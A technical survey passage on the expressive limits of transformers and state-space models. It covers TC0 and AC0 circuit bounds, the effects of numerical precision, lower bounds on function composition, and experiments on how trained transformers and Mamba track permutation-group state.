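If the circuit for one layer has depth k, the circuit for L layers has depth about kL, plus a constant for the input and output. L is the same for every text, so the depth is constant. The size is polynomial, because the network performs polynomially many operations and each has a circuit of polynomial size.

Widening a layer adds gates in parallel and lengthens the dot products, but constant-depth circuits can still compute the longer sums. The bound therefore holds even if the width grows polynomially in n.

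The same circuit also outputs the digits of each next-token probability. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) therefore treat next-word prediction as classification into many classes. They say their setup no longer applies once a model takes its own output as input.

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can track the five cups through lists of every length. Similarly, Chiang points out that a transformer can check whether the brackets of any Boolean formula match, but evaluating Boolean formulas is NC1-complete.

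Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff: the parallelism that makes training at scale possible would also restrict what the model can compute. This is plausible for constant depth, but the binary tree for composing swaps is also highly parallel, and it can track the cups.

### From hard attention to exact arithmetic

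The first bounds covered simplified transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position reads only the single position with the highest score. Michael Hahn in 2020 and Hao, Angluin and Frank in 2022 proved limits that place these networks in nonuniform AC0. With one attention head per layer, a vector after three layers depends on at most eight tokens, so it can take only polynomially many values. A short label can represent each value, however many digits the vector's entries have. Lookup tables on these labels replace the arithmetic, and finding the highest score requires comparisons but no counting.

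In 2022, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith studied saturated attention, now usually called average-hard attention, in which all positions tied for the highest score share the weight equally. One such head can compute majority. If all scores are equal and each position's value is its input bit, the average is the fraction of 1s, and the next step checks whether it exceeds one half. AC0 circuits can't compute majority, so AC0 can't be an upper bound for these transformers. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved an upper bound of TC0 for nonuniform circuits, and Lena Strobl's *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) extended it to uniform ones.

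Merrill and Sabharwal then moved to the softmax attention used in real models and assumed log precision. Their first proof gave circuits that an algorithm with logarithmic memory can construct. A second paper tightened this to DLOGTIME uniformity, as Strobl and colleagues recount in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). The second proof uses short subroutines to find the type and wiring of each node in the transformer's computation, then translates the results into information about the circuit.

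DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 contains exactly the properties of strings that a single sentence can express in first-order logic extended with a majority quantifier and a predicate that reads the binary digits of a position's number. First-order logic has the quantifiers "for every position" and "for some position", and the majority quantifier means "for more than half of all positions". For example, "more than half of the tokens are 1" takes one majority quantifier. Each sentence has a fixed length, so it nests only a fixed number of quantifiers, and each quantifier corresponds to a constant number of circuit levels. Log-precision transformers compute only properties in this class, so each one has an equivalent sentence in this logic.

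These proofs left open whether a transformer with more digits of precision could exceed the limit. Chiang settled most of this question. With average-hard attention, rational weights and no layer normalisation, every number in the network is a fraction, so no rounding is needed. Averaging up to n fractions over a common denominator multiplies the number of digits by about n. After L layers, the numbers have on the order of p × nᴸ bits, where p is the length of the position vectors' entries. This is still polynomial. With 1,000 tokens and three layers, it is about a billion times p.

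Softmax attention cannot be computed exactly with fractions, because exponentials are usually irrational. Chiang proves that softmax transformers with polynomially many bits of precision are still in TC0. The result extends to some transformers that use exact real numbers, provided that their output always stays at least 2^(−poly(n)) away from the threshold between yes and no.

| Attention | Numerical precision | Class that contains the transformer |
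|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any rational numbers | AC0 |
| Average-hard or softmax | Constant, with rounding after each addition | AC0 |
| Average-hard or softmax | Proportional to log n bits | Uniform TC0 |
| Softmax | Polynomially many bits | Uniform TC0 |
| Average-hard, no layer normalisation | Exact rational numbers | Uniform TC0 |

### What precision changes

With constant precision, a transformer can't count past a fixed limit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a running total of ones stops there. In the standard 32-bit format, the total stops at 16,777,216. Similarly, an attention weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough. Rounded addition also preserves the order of any two totals, so repeatedly adding the same number can't make a total alternate forever, as parity would require.

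This argument depends on rounding after every addition. If the hardware rounded only once, after computing the exact sum, the sign of a sum of +1s and −1s would still give the majority. Chiang warns that such choices can change what a network can compute.

The AC0 bound doesn't depend on a conjecture, because AC0 circuits provably can't compute parity. This means they can't track the cups either. If each 1 in a string swaps the first two cups and each 0 leaves them alone, the final order reveals the parity. A transformer whose precision stays constant for inputs of every length therefore can't track the cups, even if TC0 equals NC1.

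Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers with unlimited precision are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. But their network can also write unlimited intermediate tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer theorem that gives Turing completeness with only log precision, again with unlimited intermediate tokens. Together with Chiang's bounds, this suggests that the extra sequential steps matter more than the extra digits. Arbitrary real numbers are a separate case because a single real weight can hold infinitely many digits, which could encode answers that no algorithm can find.

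### The right assumption for real hardware

Real chips use fixed-size number formats, so constant precision is literally correct. Merrill and Sabharwal still prefer log precision because they think a transformer should have enough bits to point to any position, but far too few to store the whole text in one vector. They compare the 16 or 32 bits in each number with the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read.

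Log precision seems the better description at current lengths. Eighteen bits can number 256,000 positions, and a 32-bit running total can count sixty times that far. The limit that separates AC0 from TC0 would therefore appear only on texts much longer than today's. The choice of precision doesn't affect the claim that fixed-depth transformers can't compute functions outside TC0, since AC0 lies inside TC0.

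Precision beyond logarithmic may also add no expressive power. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that receive polynomially many blank tokens after the input. With constant precision and enough width to tell positions apart, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in uniform AC0. With log precision they can solve exactly those in uniform TC0, and greater width or precision does not extend this class. The results hold for both softmax and average-hard attention. They concern families of transformers, in which one simple algorithm may construct a different network for each input length.

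### How much of TC0 a transformer can use

TC0 is an upper bound, and an ordinary transformer may be much less powerful than TC0 circuits. Attention compares about n² pairs of positions per layer, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates. Svete and colleagues give this difference as the reason most theorems about transformers are only upper bounds. Blank tokens make up for the shortage by adding positions to compare, so with n² of them, attention compares about n⁴ pairs per layer.

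Extra width can serve the same purpose. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that log-precision transformers capture all of TC0 if their width can grow polynomially in n. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can also evaluate a threshold circuit written out in its prompt, which then supplies both the circuit's wiring and the space to compute it. A deployed model usually has none of these advantages. Its width doesn't grow with the length of the text, and users don't add a million blank tokens to a thousand-token prompt.

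The limits on state tracking are known more precisely, at least for average-hard attention. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise in one pass. Barrington and colleagues proved in 1992 that each regular language is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, which is AC0 with added gates that count modulo a fixed number. Chiang notes that average-hard transformers can recognise every regular language in ACC0 if they have suitable position vectors. They can therefore track four cups through a list of any length, but they cannot track five if TC0 ≠ NC1. The result for four cups shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

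### Limits that need no conjecture

Eric Allender proved in 1999 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuits can't compute the permanent of a matrix. Fixed-depth transformers with log precision lie in that class, so they can't compute the permanent exactly for matrices of every size. This limit is unconditional, and it follows from the uniform bounds but not from the earlier nonuniform ones.

Researchers have also studied function composition, which means looking up one item and using the result to look up another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single attention layer can't reliably compose two functions once their domain is larger than the layer's parameters. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended this to any fixed number of layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They describe their result as the first unconditional lower bound for multi-layer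 decoders, which are transformers in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions. Nearly all current language models are decoders.

A document might list who is on duty at each warehouse on each day, then which warehouse holds each product, and end by naming a product and a day. The task is to name the person on duty that day at the warehouse holding that product. At the last position, a transformer can retrieve the product in the first layer, its warehouse in the second and the person in the third.

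The number of layers needed depends on the order of the document. When the model processes an entry in the product list, it can attend to the duty list, but the day appears later, so it would have to store the whole rota for that entry's warehouse. If the day came first, the model could look up the right person for each entry in advance and use one fewer layer.

The general task has L functions, with the last one needed printed first:

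i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1}).

The text gives i₀ after the functions, and the choices w₁, …, w_{L−1} at the very end. Let H be the number of attention heads, d the number of entries per head and p the number of bits per entry. Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with L layers fails whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

With L + 1 layers, a polylogarithmic number of parameters (a fixed power of log n) is enough, so the extra layer removes the need for polynomial width.

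The proof treats the network as a group of players who communicate in rounds, one round per layer. Each player holds one section of the text and may question only players with earlier sections. A reply can carry at most 2Hdp bits for each token in the questioner's section. Earlier sections are much longer than later ones, so no player can obtain all of an earlier section. Players also can't remember the questions they answer. Chen and colleagues construct, round by round, a large set of versions of the early tables that produce identical messages. After L rounds, some of these versions still require different answers, but the last player can't tell them apart.

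A similar proof for encoders, in which every position reads the whole text, would be much harder. Chen and colleagues show that proving even a lower bound of n^ε on an encoder's size, for a constant ε above 0, would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits. Encoders also do better on this task because every position can see the final choices, so the network can combine the lookups in pairs and needs only about log L layers.

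The theorem's bound is too weak to imply that a real model would fail. For two layers, the right-hand side is n^(1/256), which is about 1.05 for a text of 256,000 tokens. A two-layer transformer with 16-bit numbers and the head count and size used in GPT-3 (96 heads per layer, 128 entries each) has Hdp = 196,608, so the theorem would apply to it only for texts of more than about 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ tokens. The theorem is valuable because it shows, without assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, that depth and width aren't interchangeable.

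It also shows that a small transformer can fail even on problems in AC0, the subclass of TC0 whose circuits have no counting gates. A table lookup needs only AND and OR gates, so composing a fixed number of lookups is a problem in AC0. But for any fixed number of layers, some such problem is too hard for a decoder whose Hdp grows more slowly than every power of n.

In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (August 2026), Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues used this bound to compare transformers with quantum circuits. Their function is also an iterated lookup, but its input contains many copies of each table and index. The copies help because sending one value to many places adds depth to a quantum circuit. The circuit must check that the copies agree, since the function's value depends on this. A quantum circuit of depth proportional to log log n, followed by one ordinary AND gate,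 can compute the function, while a decoder of constant depth needs a width Hdp of at least n^c for some constant c above 0.

The proof reduces the new function to the one Chen and colleagues studied and gives a somewhat weaker bound. Arunachalam and colleagues stress that the separation is entirely theoretical and that the bound fails if the transformer can write intermediate tokens. The separation is weak evidence for a quantum advantage over language models in general, because the function was designed to exploit one weakness of shallow decoders.

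Researchers now also use composition to test forms of attention that need less computation, such as linear attention, where computation grows in proportion to n instead of n². *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, in networks that mix linear and ordinary attention layers, the linear layers add very little on this task, even when their number is exponential in the number of ordinary layers.

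## What transformers learn when they are trained to track state

The most direct way to track the cups is to apply one swap at a time. A transformer that applied one swap per layer would need a hundred layers for a hundred swaps, but much shallower transformers learn to track state through lists of that length. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) explained how this is possible and tested which solutions transformers learn in training.

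Liu and colleagues studied finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states and the update rule qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), where σₜ is the tth input and qₜ is the state after it. They call a family of networks a shortcut if it exactly computes all the states for T inputs with a depth that grows more slowly than T. They look for shortcuts of at most polynomial width, because a wide enough network could memorise the answer to every input sequence.

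### Composing updates in a tree

Shortcuts exist because a network can compose updates in a binary tree, as with the cups, without knowing the state they act on.

In Liu and colleagues' construction, each position starts with its own update, stored as a list of where each of the five places goes. In the first layer, each position combines its update with the one before it. In the second layer it reads two positions back, in the third four, and so on. Position 8 therefore covers updates 7 and 8 after one layer and updates 5 to 8 after two. In the third layer it reads position 4, which already covers updates 1 to 4, so it now has the combined effect of all eight.

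After l layers, each position covers the last 2ˡ updates, so covering T updates takes log₂ T layers, rounded up. That is seven layers for a hundred updates and twenty for 2²⁰ updates (about a million).

Each layer uses two attention heads. One reads the vector at the current position, and the other reads the vector 2ˡ⁻¹ places back. Positions are encoded as points on a circle, so rotating by a fixed angle gives the position to read. The feed-forward network then composes the two lists. For five cups, the vectors need only twelve entries however long the text is, but some weights must grow with T so that the softmax concentrates on one position.

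This doesn't conflict with the TC0 bound, since the depth still grows with T.

### Counters and memory cells

Some automata have shortcuts of constant depth, regardless of input length. Liu and colleagues derive these from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks any finite automaton into a cascade of simpler ones. Each automaton in the cascade receives the original input and the states of the earlier ones. The cascade needs only two kinds of parts: memory cells, which hold the last value written to them, and simple groups, which have no smaller factors. If all the groups are solvable, the simple groups are counters modulo a prime number.

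A single transformer layer can implement either part. For a memory cell, an attention head attends to the most recent token that writes a value. Suppose a counter modulo 3 receives the inputs 2, 1, 0, 2, 2. The running totals are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7, so the states are 2, 0, 0, 2 and 1. The attention head gives each token so far a weight of 1/(2T), where T is the sequence length, and puts the remaining weight on a padding token with value zero. Here each weight is 1/10, so the output at the last position is 7/10. The feed-forward network then acts as a lookup table that maps 7/10 to the remainder 1.

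The table needs an entry for every total that can occur, so its size grows with T. For a counter modulo 3 and 100 inputs, the proof uses 1,200 hidden units.

More complicated solvable automata need several such layers. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a car on a circular track can advance or reverse direction. One stage counts the reversals and another adds up the signed advances, as in the three-cup circuit for flips and rotations. For a solvable automaton with |Q| states, the depth is at most on the order of |Q|² log |Q|, regardless of T. Automata that involve a non-solvable group such as A5 have no such shortcuts unless TC0 = NC1.

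### Training on lists of a hundred updates

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) stresses that proving suitable weights exist does not show that training can find them. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, similar to GPT-2, on 19 automata. Each model read 100 random inputs and had to output the state after each one. There were far too many possible sequences to memorise. The table gives the percentage of states that the best of twenty runs got right, for some of the groups.

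| Group | Solvable | 3 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Yes | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| S3 | Yes | 47.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A4 | Yes | 49.1 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 | Yes | 22.0 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| A5 | No | 32.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S5 | No | 14.6 | 28.4 | 51.8 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Training therefore finds shortcuts even for the hard groups, but they don't use depth very efficiently. An eight-layer tree would get every state right for S5, while the best trained eight-layer network got about half. Training was also unreliable. The median eight-layer run on parity reached only 84.9%, although a single layer is enough in theory.

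In these results, the number of layers needed doesn't follow the boundary between solvable and non-solvable groups. S4 has a constant-depth solution and S5 is believed to have none, yet both needed 13 layers to pass 99% accuracy. A5 needed only seven. A binary tree that combines a hundred updates also has seven levels and works for any group, so at this length a constant-depth solution doesn't necessarily use fewer layers. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because A5 had three possible inputs and S5 had eight. Liu and colleagues also point out that larger groups have more informative labels.

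### Shifted and longer inputs

The lookup table in the counter construction suggests how a learned shortcut could fail. A network that computes parity by counting the 1s and looking up the count may be wrong for counts that were rare in its training data.

Liu and colleagues tested this on networks trained on 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. When they varied the share of 1s from 5% to 95%, accuracy fell as the share moved away from half. Accuracy also fell as the number of 1s moved away from the usual count, which fits the counting explanation. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state at every token, stayed at 100% accuracy throughout.

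Performance also dropped sharply on longer strings. Unfamiliar position vectors were part of the problem, since randomly shifting the positions during training reduced the drop but didn't remove it. One explanation for the remaining drop is that a random 128-bit string has about 64 ones, while no training string could have more than 40.

Liu and colleagues got transformers to generalise to longer strings by training them to write down each state before the next input and biasing their attention towards recent tokens. But this replaces the shortcut with one sequential step per update. Writing down the states didn't help without the bias, probably because the network could still use the shortcut instead of the written states.

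### Two learned algorithms

Accuracy alone doesn't show which shortcut a network uses. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal vectors of trained models. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, an open 160-million-parameter language model pretrained on ordinary text. They also used other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, both pretrained and trained from scratch. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations from S3 or S5, set aside a tenth for analysis, and trained each model to output the state after every permutation.

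One of their methods was probing, which trains a small classifier, here a linear one, to predict a quantity such as the current state from a model's vectors at a given layer. If the model applied one permutation per layer, the share of positions whose state the probe could predict would rise steadily with depth. If the model combined permutations in a tree, that share would double with each layer. If it used a constant-depth algorithm, the share would reach 100% after a fixed number of layers.

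Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so Li and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a list of permutations, then on a copy with a different first permutation. In the second run, they replaced the vectors at positions 1 to t in one layer with those from the first run and checked whether the original answer returned. If it did, those vectors carried the information about the first permutation that the answer depended on. If the model combines the permutations in a tree, this information moves towards the end of the list in steps that double in length, so the prefix that must be restored doubles with each layer.

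Both methods gave the doubling pattern in every cluster of models, for S3 as well as S5. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. They also found no fully constant-depth solution, even for S3, where one exists.

About half of the GPT-2 models appeared to use only the tree. The others first computed the parity of the state. A permutation is even or odd according to the number of swaps needed to make it, and the product is odd when the list contains an odd number of odd permutations. Counting the odd permutations takes a fixed number of layers and rules out half the states, which leaves 60 of 120 for S5. The model then uses a tree-like process to find the correct state among those that remain.

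The attention patterns support this account. In parity-first models, some early heads attended mainly to odd permutations. For S5, the strongest such head attended more to odd permutations than to even ones at 84% of the list lengths tested, compared with 6% for the strongest head in a tree model. In parity-first S3 models, a probe at about the second layer assigned the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if the model represents only the parity at that point.

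Both kinds of model were almost perfect on lists up to about the training length, and then accuracy fell steeply. Parity-first models still got the parity right at some lengths where they got the state wrong. In tree models, both failed at the same length, but these models generally stayed accurate on longer lists than parity-first models did.

Which algorithm a model learned depended on small differences in training. For some models, changing only the order of the training data changed the algorithm. Pythia models tended to learn the tree method if they were pretrained and the parity-first method if they were not, while model size mattered little. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by choosing what a model learned first. Models that first learned to predict parity later used the parity-first method, and models that first learned to predict documents with uneven word frequencies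 later used the tree method.

Each algorithm should produce these patterns, but finding them doesn't prove that a model uses that algorithm, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The attention patterns in tree models looked like several overlapping trees with redundant links. In parity-first models, the second stage seems to rely on a brittle mechanism that may involve memorisation. There is good evidence that the models combine longer and longer stretches of the list, but weaker evidence about exactly how.

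### Depth, data and the order of learning

In later experiments, too, trained transformers handled longer lists when they had more layers. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) reports the longest A5 list on which transformers exceeded 90% accuracy at each depth from one to eight layers. This length followed the trend of the theoretical bound, which roughly doubles with each extra layer. Width can't easily replace depth. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that on lists beyond the training length, larger transformers of fixed depth gained much less than transformers that reuse their layers. On much longer lists, even the transformers that reuse their layers fell to near chance.

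In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), transformers learned long A5 lists only when training started with lists of two, then four, and so on up to a maximum length. The paper suggests that errors on early tokens turn the training signal from later tokens into noise. Liu and colleagues succeeded at length 100 without such a curriculum, but they used only three different inputs and reported the best of twenty runs.

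*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation of why short examples help. It analyses an idealised transformer trained on a mixture of tasks that require chains of 1, 2, 4 or more lookups. Each layer receives no training signal until the layer before it has learned its part, so the network learns the shortest chains first, and each later layer doubles the length. Without the short tasks, the first layers would have no training signal. Labels after every update probably help in a similar way with the cups, because the first few labels in a long list are the answers for short lists.

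The amount of data needed also grows quickly. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest training set with which a six-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo m. For up to 20 numbers modulo 5, the model needed about two million examples when it had to output the running total as it read each number. When it could read all the numbers before writing out the running totals one by one, 1,700 examples were enough. When it was trained to output only the final sum, it failed on all but the smallest problems.

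Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that transformers learned the task fairly efficiently at a single fixed length but needed much more data for a range of lengths. Training on one length hardly helped with others, and sometimes made them harder to learn. They conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length, which would explain the steep fall in performance beyond the training range. Adding recurrent layers doesn't automatically solve this, because the attention layers in mixed networks still tend to adopt shortcuts that fail on longer inputs, according to *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025).

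### Pretrained models and boxes

All these models were trained specifically on state tracking. Li and colleagues left open whether language models use the same algorithms for situations described in ordinary sentences. Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied this in pretrained models, without further training, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then ask what one of the boxes contains.

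Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on code, at the last token before the answer. The probes could tell whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For the location of each object among all seven boxes, accuracy was below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. So the model doesn't seem to store the contents of every box at that token. Earlier states of the queried box also did not appear in earlier layers, where they would be if the model applied the instructions in order. The model appears to gather the relevant information from the whole text at once, when it reaches the question.

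The model handles removal by tagging the removed object, which makes its name less likely in the answer for any box. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict mistakes, confirmed them in the model's behaviour, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

Tang and colleagues contrast their results with the layer-by-layer composition that Li and colleagues found. They suspect the results differ because their own instructions name every object that moves. That seems right, and it makes the two results compatible. When every instruction names the object and its boxes, the last instruction that mentions an object determines where it is, so a model can look up the location without composing the earlier moves. In the cups problem, a swap names only positions, so which cup moves depends on all the earlier swaps. The box experiments therefore show that pretrained models avoid sequential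 work when the text allows it, but they don't test how these models handle problems as hard as S5.

### From trained networks to limits

When a trained network succeeds, its accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy of the bounded optimum, the best predictor its architecture can implement. The 16-layer networks tracked S5 with 99.9% accuracy at length 100, so the best 16-layer network of that size does at least as well on average at that length. A network's failure is much weaker evidence about the bounded optimum, because better training might have found better weights.

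In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models that had learned to write out intermediate steps solved parity perfectly up to length 256, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased those steps. Parity doesn't require the steps, however, since four-layer models trained without them, but with a label at every position, solved it in 15 of 18 runs.

Tests on longer lists have a different limitation. The TC0 bound concerns the best weights for each length, while these tests apply weights chosen for short lists to long ones. Retraining at each length, with the depth held fixed, comes closer to what the theorem describes. Even then, if the maximum length a model can handle doubles with each added layer, that doesn't show that the added layers are necessary. Li and colleagues found the same doubling for S3, where a constant-depth solution exists but training didn't find it.

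Training loss also doesn't determine how a network behaves as its context grows. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on lists of permutations that lengthened in stages. After the stage with 25 permutations, all five were perfect at that length. On lists of 50, the two that had learned the tree still worked, while the three that used the parity-first method failed. So if the training data contains only short lists, making the network larger or its loss lower doesn't guarantee that it approaches the optimal predictor on long ones.

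## State-space models with diagonal transitions: S4 and Mamba

A recurrent network can track the cups by holding the current row in its hidden state and applying one swap per token, so it needs no extra layers for a longer list of swaps. Researchers developed state-space models partly in the hope of combining this ability with fast parallel training. However, the simple linear updates that make training fast also keep the two best-known designs, S4 (2021) and Mamba (2023), inside TC0.

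### Unrolling the recurrence

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, write the layers of both models in one general form:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t, hₜ is the hidden state and yₜ is the output. The four matrices may depend on the current token but not on the state. A nonlinear function comes after each layer, outside the recurrence.

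If the state starts at zero, substituting the first equation into itself gives

h₁ = B₁x₁

h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

and in general

hₜ = the sum over j = 1, …, t of (AₜAₜ₋₁⋯Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼxⱼ.

Each token contributes its own input, multiplied by the transition matrices of all later tokens. Given these matrix products, a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the contributions in parallel and add them, just as it adds the terms in an attention layer. Merrill and colleagues prove that if constant-depth threshold circuits can also compute the products, they can compute the whole layer.

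The proof concerns the unrolled sum with log precision. Computing the recurrence step by step, with rounding after each step, may give a slightly different result. Merrill and colleagues assume the difference is negligible, since otherwise the model would hardly be usable.

### Products that a shallow circuit can compute

In the S4 model, the transition matrix A is the same at every step, so a product of m transitions is the power Aᵐ. Every high power of a fixed-size matrix is a combination of a few low powers. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) satisfies A² = A + I, where I is the identity matrix, so A³ = 2A + I and A¹⁰ = 55A + 34I. The circuit can find the two coefficients by polynomial division, which takes constant depth, instead of multiplying ten matrices in sequence. Mereghetti and Palano proved this for integer matrices in 2000, and Merrill and colleagues extended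 it to log-precision numbers.

In Mamba, the transition matrix changes from token to token but is always diagonal. It equals Aₜ = exp(δₜA), where A is a fixed diagonal matrix with negative entries and δₜ is a positive step size computed from the token. A larger δₜ erases more of the old state. Diagonal matrices are multiplied entry by entry, so diag(0.5, 0.9) times diag(0.8, 0.1) is diag(0.4, 0.09). The long matrix product therefore splits into separate products of ordinary numbers, for which Hesse, Allender and Barrington gave constant-depth circuits. A wider state adds more of these products in parallel, without adding depth.

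The argument also covers transitions of the form W diag(aₜ) W⁻¹ if the matrix W is the same for every token. In a product of such transitions, each W⁻¹ cancels the W next to it, which again leaves only diagonal matrices to multiply.

Swaps of the five cups don't have this form, because the product of their 5 × 5 matrices depends on the order, whereas transitions that share one W always commute. Multiplying a list of the swap matrices is the word problem of S5, so it is outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1.

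Under the same conjecture, no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through lists of every length. The developers of S4 had argued in an earlier paper that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent network, but Merrill and colleagues point out that this result assumed an unlimited number of layers.

They also show that the limit applies to tracking the pieces on a chessboard when each move is given only as a starting square and a destination. They place a rook and four queens in a row and translate each swap into a series of legal moves (twelve in their example). Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier, much as naming every object did in the box texts.

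### Training on groups of sixty elements

Merrill and colleagues then tested whether trained models show this limit. They chose three groups with 60 elements each, so the tasks would differ only in how the elements combine. Z60 is addition modulo 60, which is commutative. A4 × Z5, whose elements pair an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5, is solvable but not commutative. A5 is not solvable.

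Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer, the S4 model, Mamba, a simple recurrent network with a nonlinear update, and a variant of S4 whose full transition matrix depends on the token. Each model had to output the running product at every position. The training data contained sequences of one chosen length, plus all 3,600 pairs of elements. For each length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy, counting a sequence as correct only if every position was right.

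One layer of the recurrent network or the S4 variant was enough for all three groups at every length tested. For the two non-commutative groups, the transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The transformer often needed more layers than the two state-space models to track state, and never fewer.

The growth for A5 is expected, given the theorem. The growth for A4 × Z5 is more surprising, because its word problem is in TC0. Merrill and colleagues suggested that either these architectures can't express a constant-depth solution or training doesn't find one. Later work supports different explanations for transformers and Mamba. Average-hard transformers can track any solvable group at fixed depth, so for transformers the problem is probably training. Mamba with finite precision can't express a solution that works at every length.

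These tests used the same lengths for training and evaluation. When Ebrahimi and colleagues extended their addition experiments to permutations from S5, transformers again learned largely separate solutions for each length, and so did Mamba, to a lesser extent.

### Why Mamba cannot compute parity

Two families inside TC0 can still have different bounded optima if they cover different parts of the class. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) determines which regular languages Mamba can recognize. Its analysis puts no limit on the number of bits before the binary point but allows only a fixed number after it.

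Mamba's transition entries are exponentials of negative numbers, so they lie between 0 and 1. If the input is all 1s, each entry of the first layer's state follows h → ah + b with the same a and b at every step, while the correct parity alternates between odd and even.

On a string of 1s with a = 0.5 and b = 1, the state entry goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 as it approaches 2. After ten 1s it is within 0.002 of 2, and with a fixed number of bits after the binary point it soon stops changing. With a = 1, the entry counts the 1s without limit, so it determines their parity. But the layer normalises its output to a standard size, and the normalised vectors for counts of 1,000 and 1,001 are almost identical. For long enough strings, rounding removes the difference. Once the first layer's output stops changing, the second layer receives a constant input, and the same argument applies to it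 and each later layer.

A negative entry in the transition matrix would let the model compute parity. If each 1 multiplies a one-number state by −1 and each 0 leaves it unchanged, the sign of the state gives the parity of an input of any length.

S4 can use complex transitions, which rotate the state. But its transition is the same for every token, so a 0 rotates the state as far as a 1 does. Sarrof and colleagues prove that such models can't compute parity at finite precision either, at least when the rotation angles are rational fractions of a full turn. To compute parity, a diagonal model needs transitions that depend on the token and can be negative or complex.

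Neither result relies on TC0 ≠ NC1. Since TC0 contains parity, finite-precision versions of Mamba and S4 fall well short of the upper bound.

### What Mamba can track

More generally, Sarrof and colleagues prove that models with non-negative, token-dependent gates can recognise a regular language at finite precision exactly when it is star-free. A star-free language can be defined from single symbols using concatenation, union and complement, without the star operator, which means "repeat any number of times". The language made up of 01, 0101, 010101 and so on is star-free despite the repetition, because it contains exactly the strings that start with 0, end with 1 and contain neither 00 nor 11. Regular languages that require counting modulo some number, such as parity, are not star-free.

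Mamba can handle every star-free language because it can implement memory cells. A gate of 0 erases the old value so that the layer can write a new one, and a gate of 1 with no new input keeps the old value. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, automata without group components can be built from such cells.

The simplest test is a language of write, read and ignore instructions, each followed by a bit. The bit after a read must match the most recently written bit. Two state-space layers can track that bit over inputs of any length with the same weights. The first layer stores the last instruction, and the second stores a bit only when that instruction was "write". A transformer must find the most recent write among all the earlier ones, which becomes harder as the input grows.

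A one-layer Mamba reached zero errors after about 1,400 training steps, even when writes and reads were farther apart than usual. Sarrof and colleagues suspect that Mamba's built-in short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, replaced the first of the two layers. An earlier study had found that transformers still made occasional mistakes on this task after 10,000 steps.

Sarrof and colleagues also trained Mamba on 27 formal languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested it on strings of up to 100. It learned all 11 star-free languages and remained accurate on the longer strings, but did poorly on all seven regular languages that are not star-free. Transformers had mixed results and failed on longer strings from some star-free languages.

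The other nine languages required unbounded counting, such as checking that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Mamba learned these at the training lengths but generalised worse than transformers, probably because the counts keep growing, whereas the state for a star-free language stays within fixed bounds.

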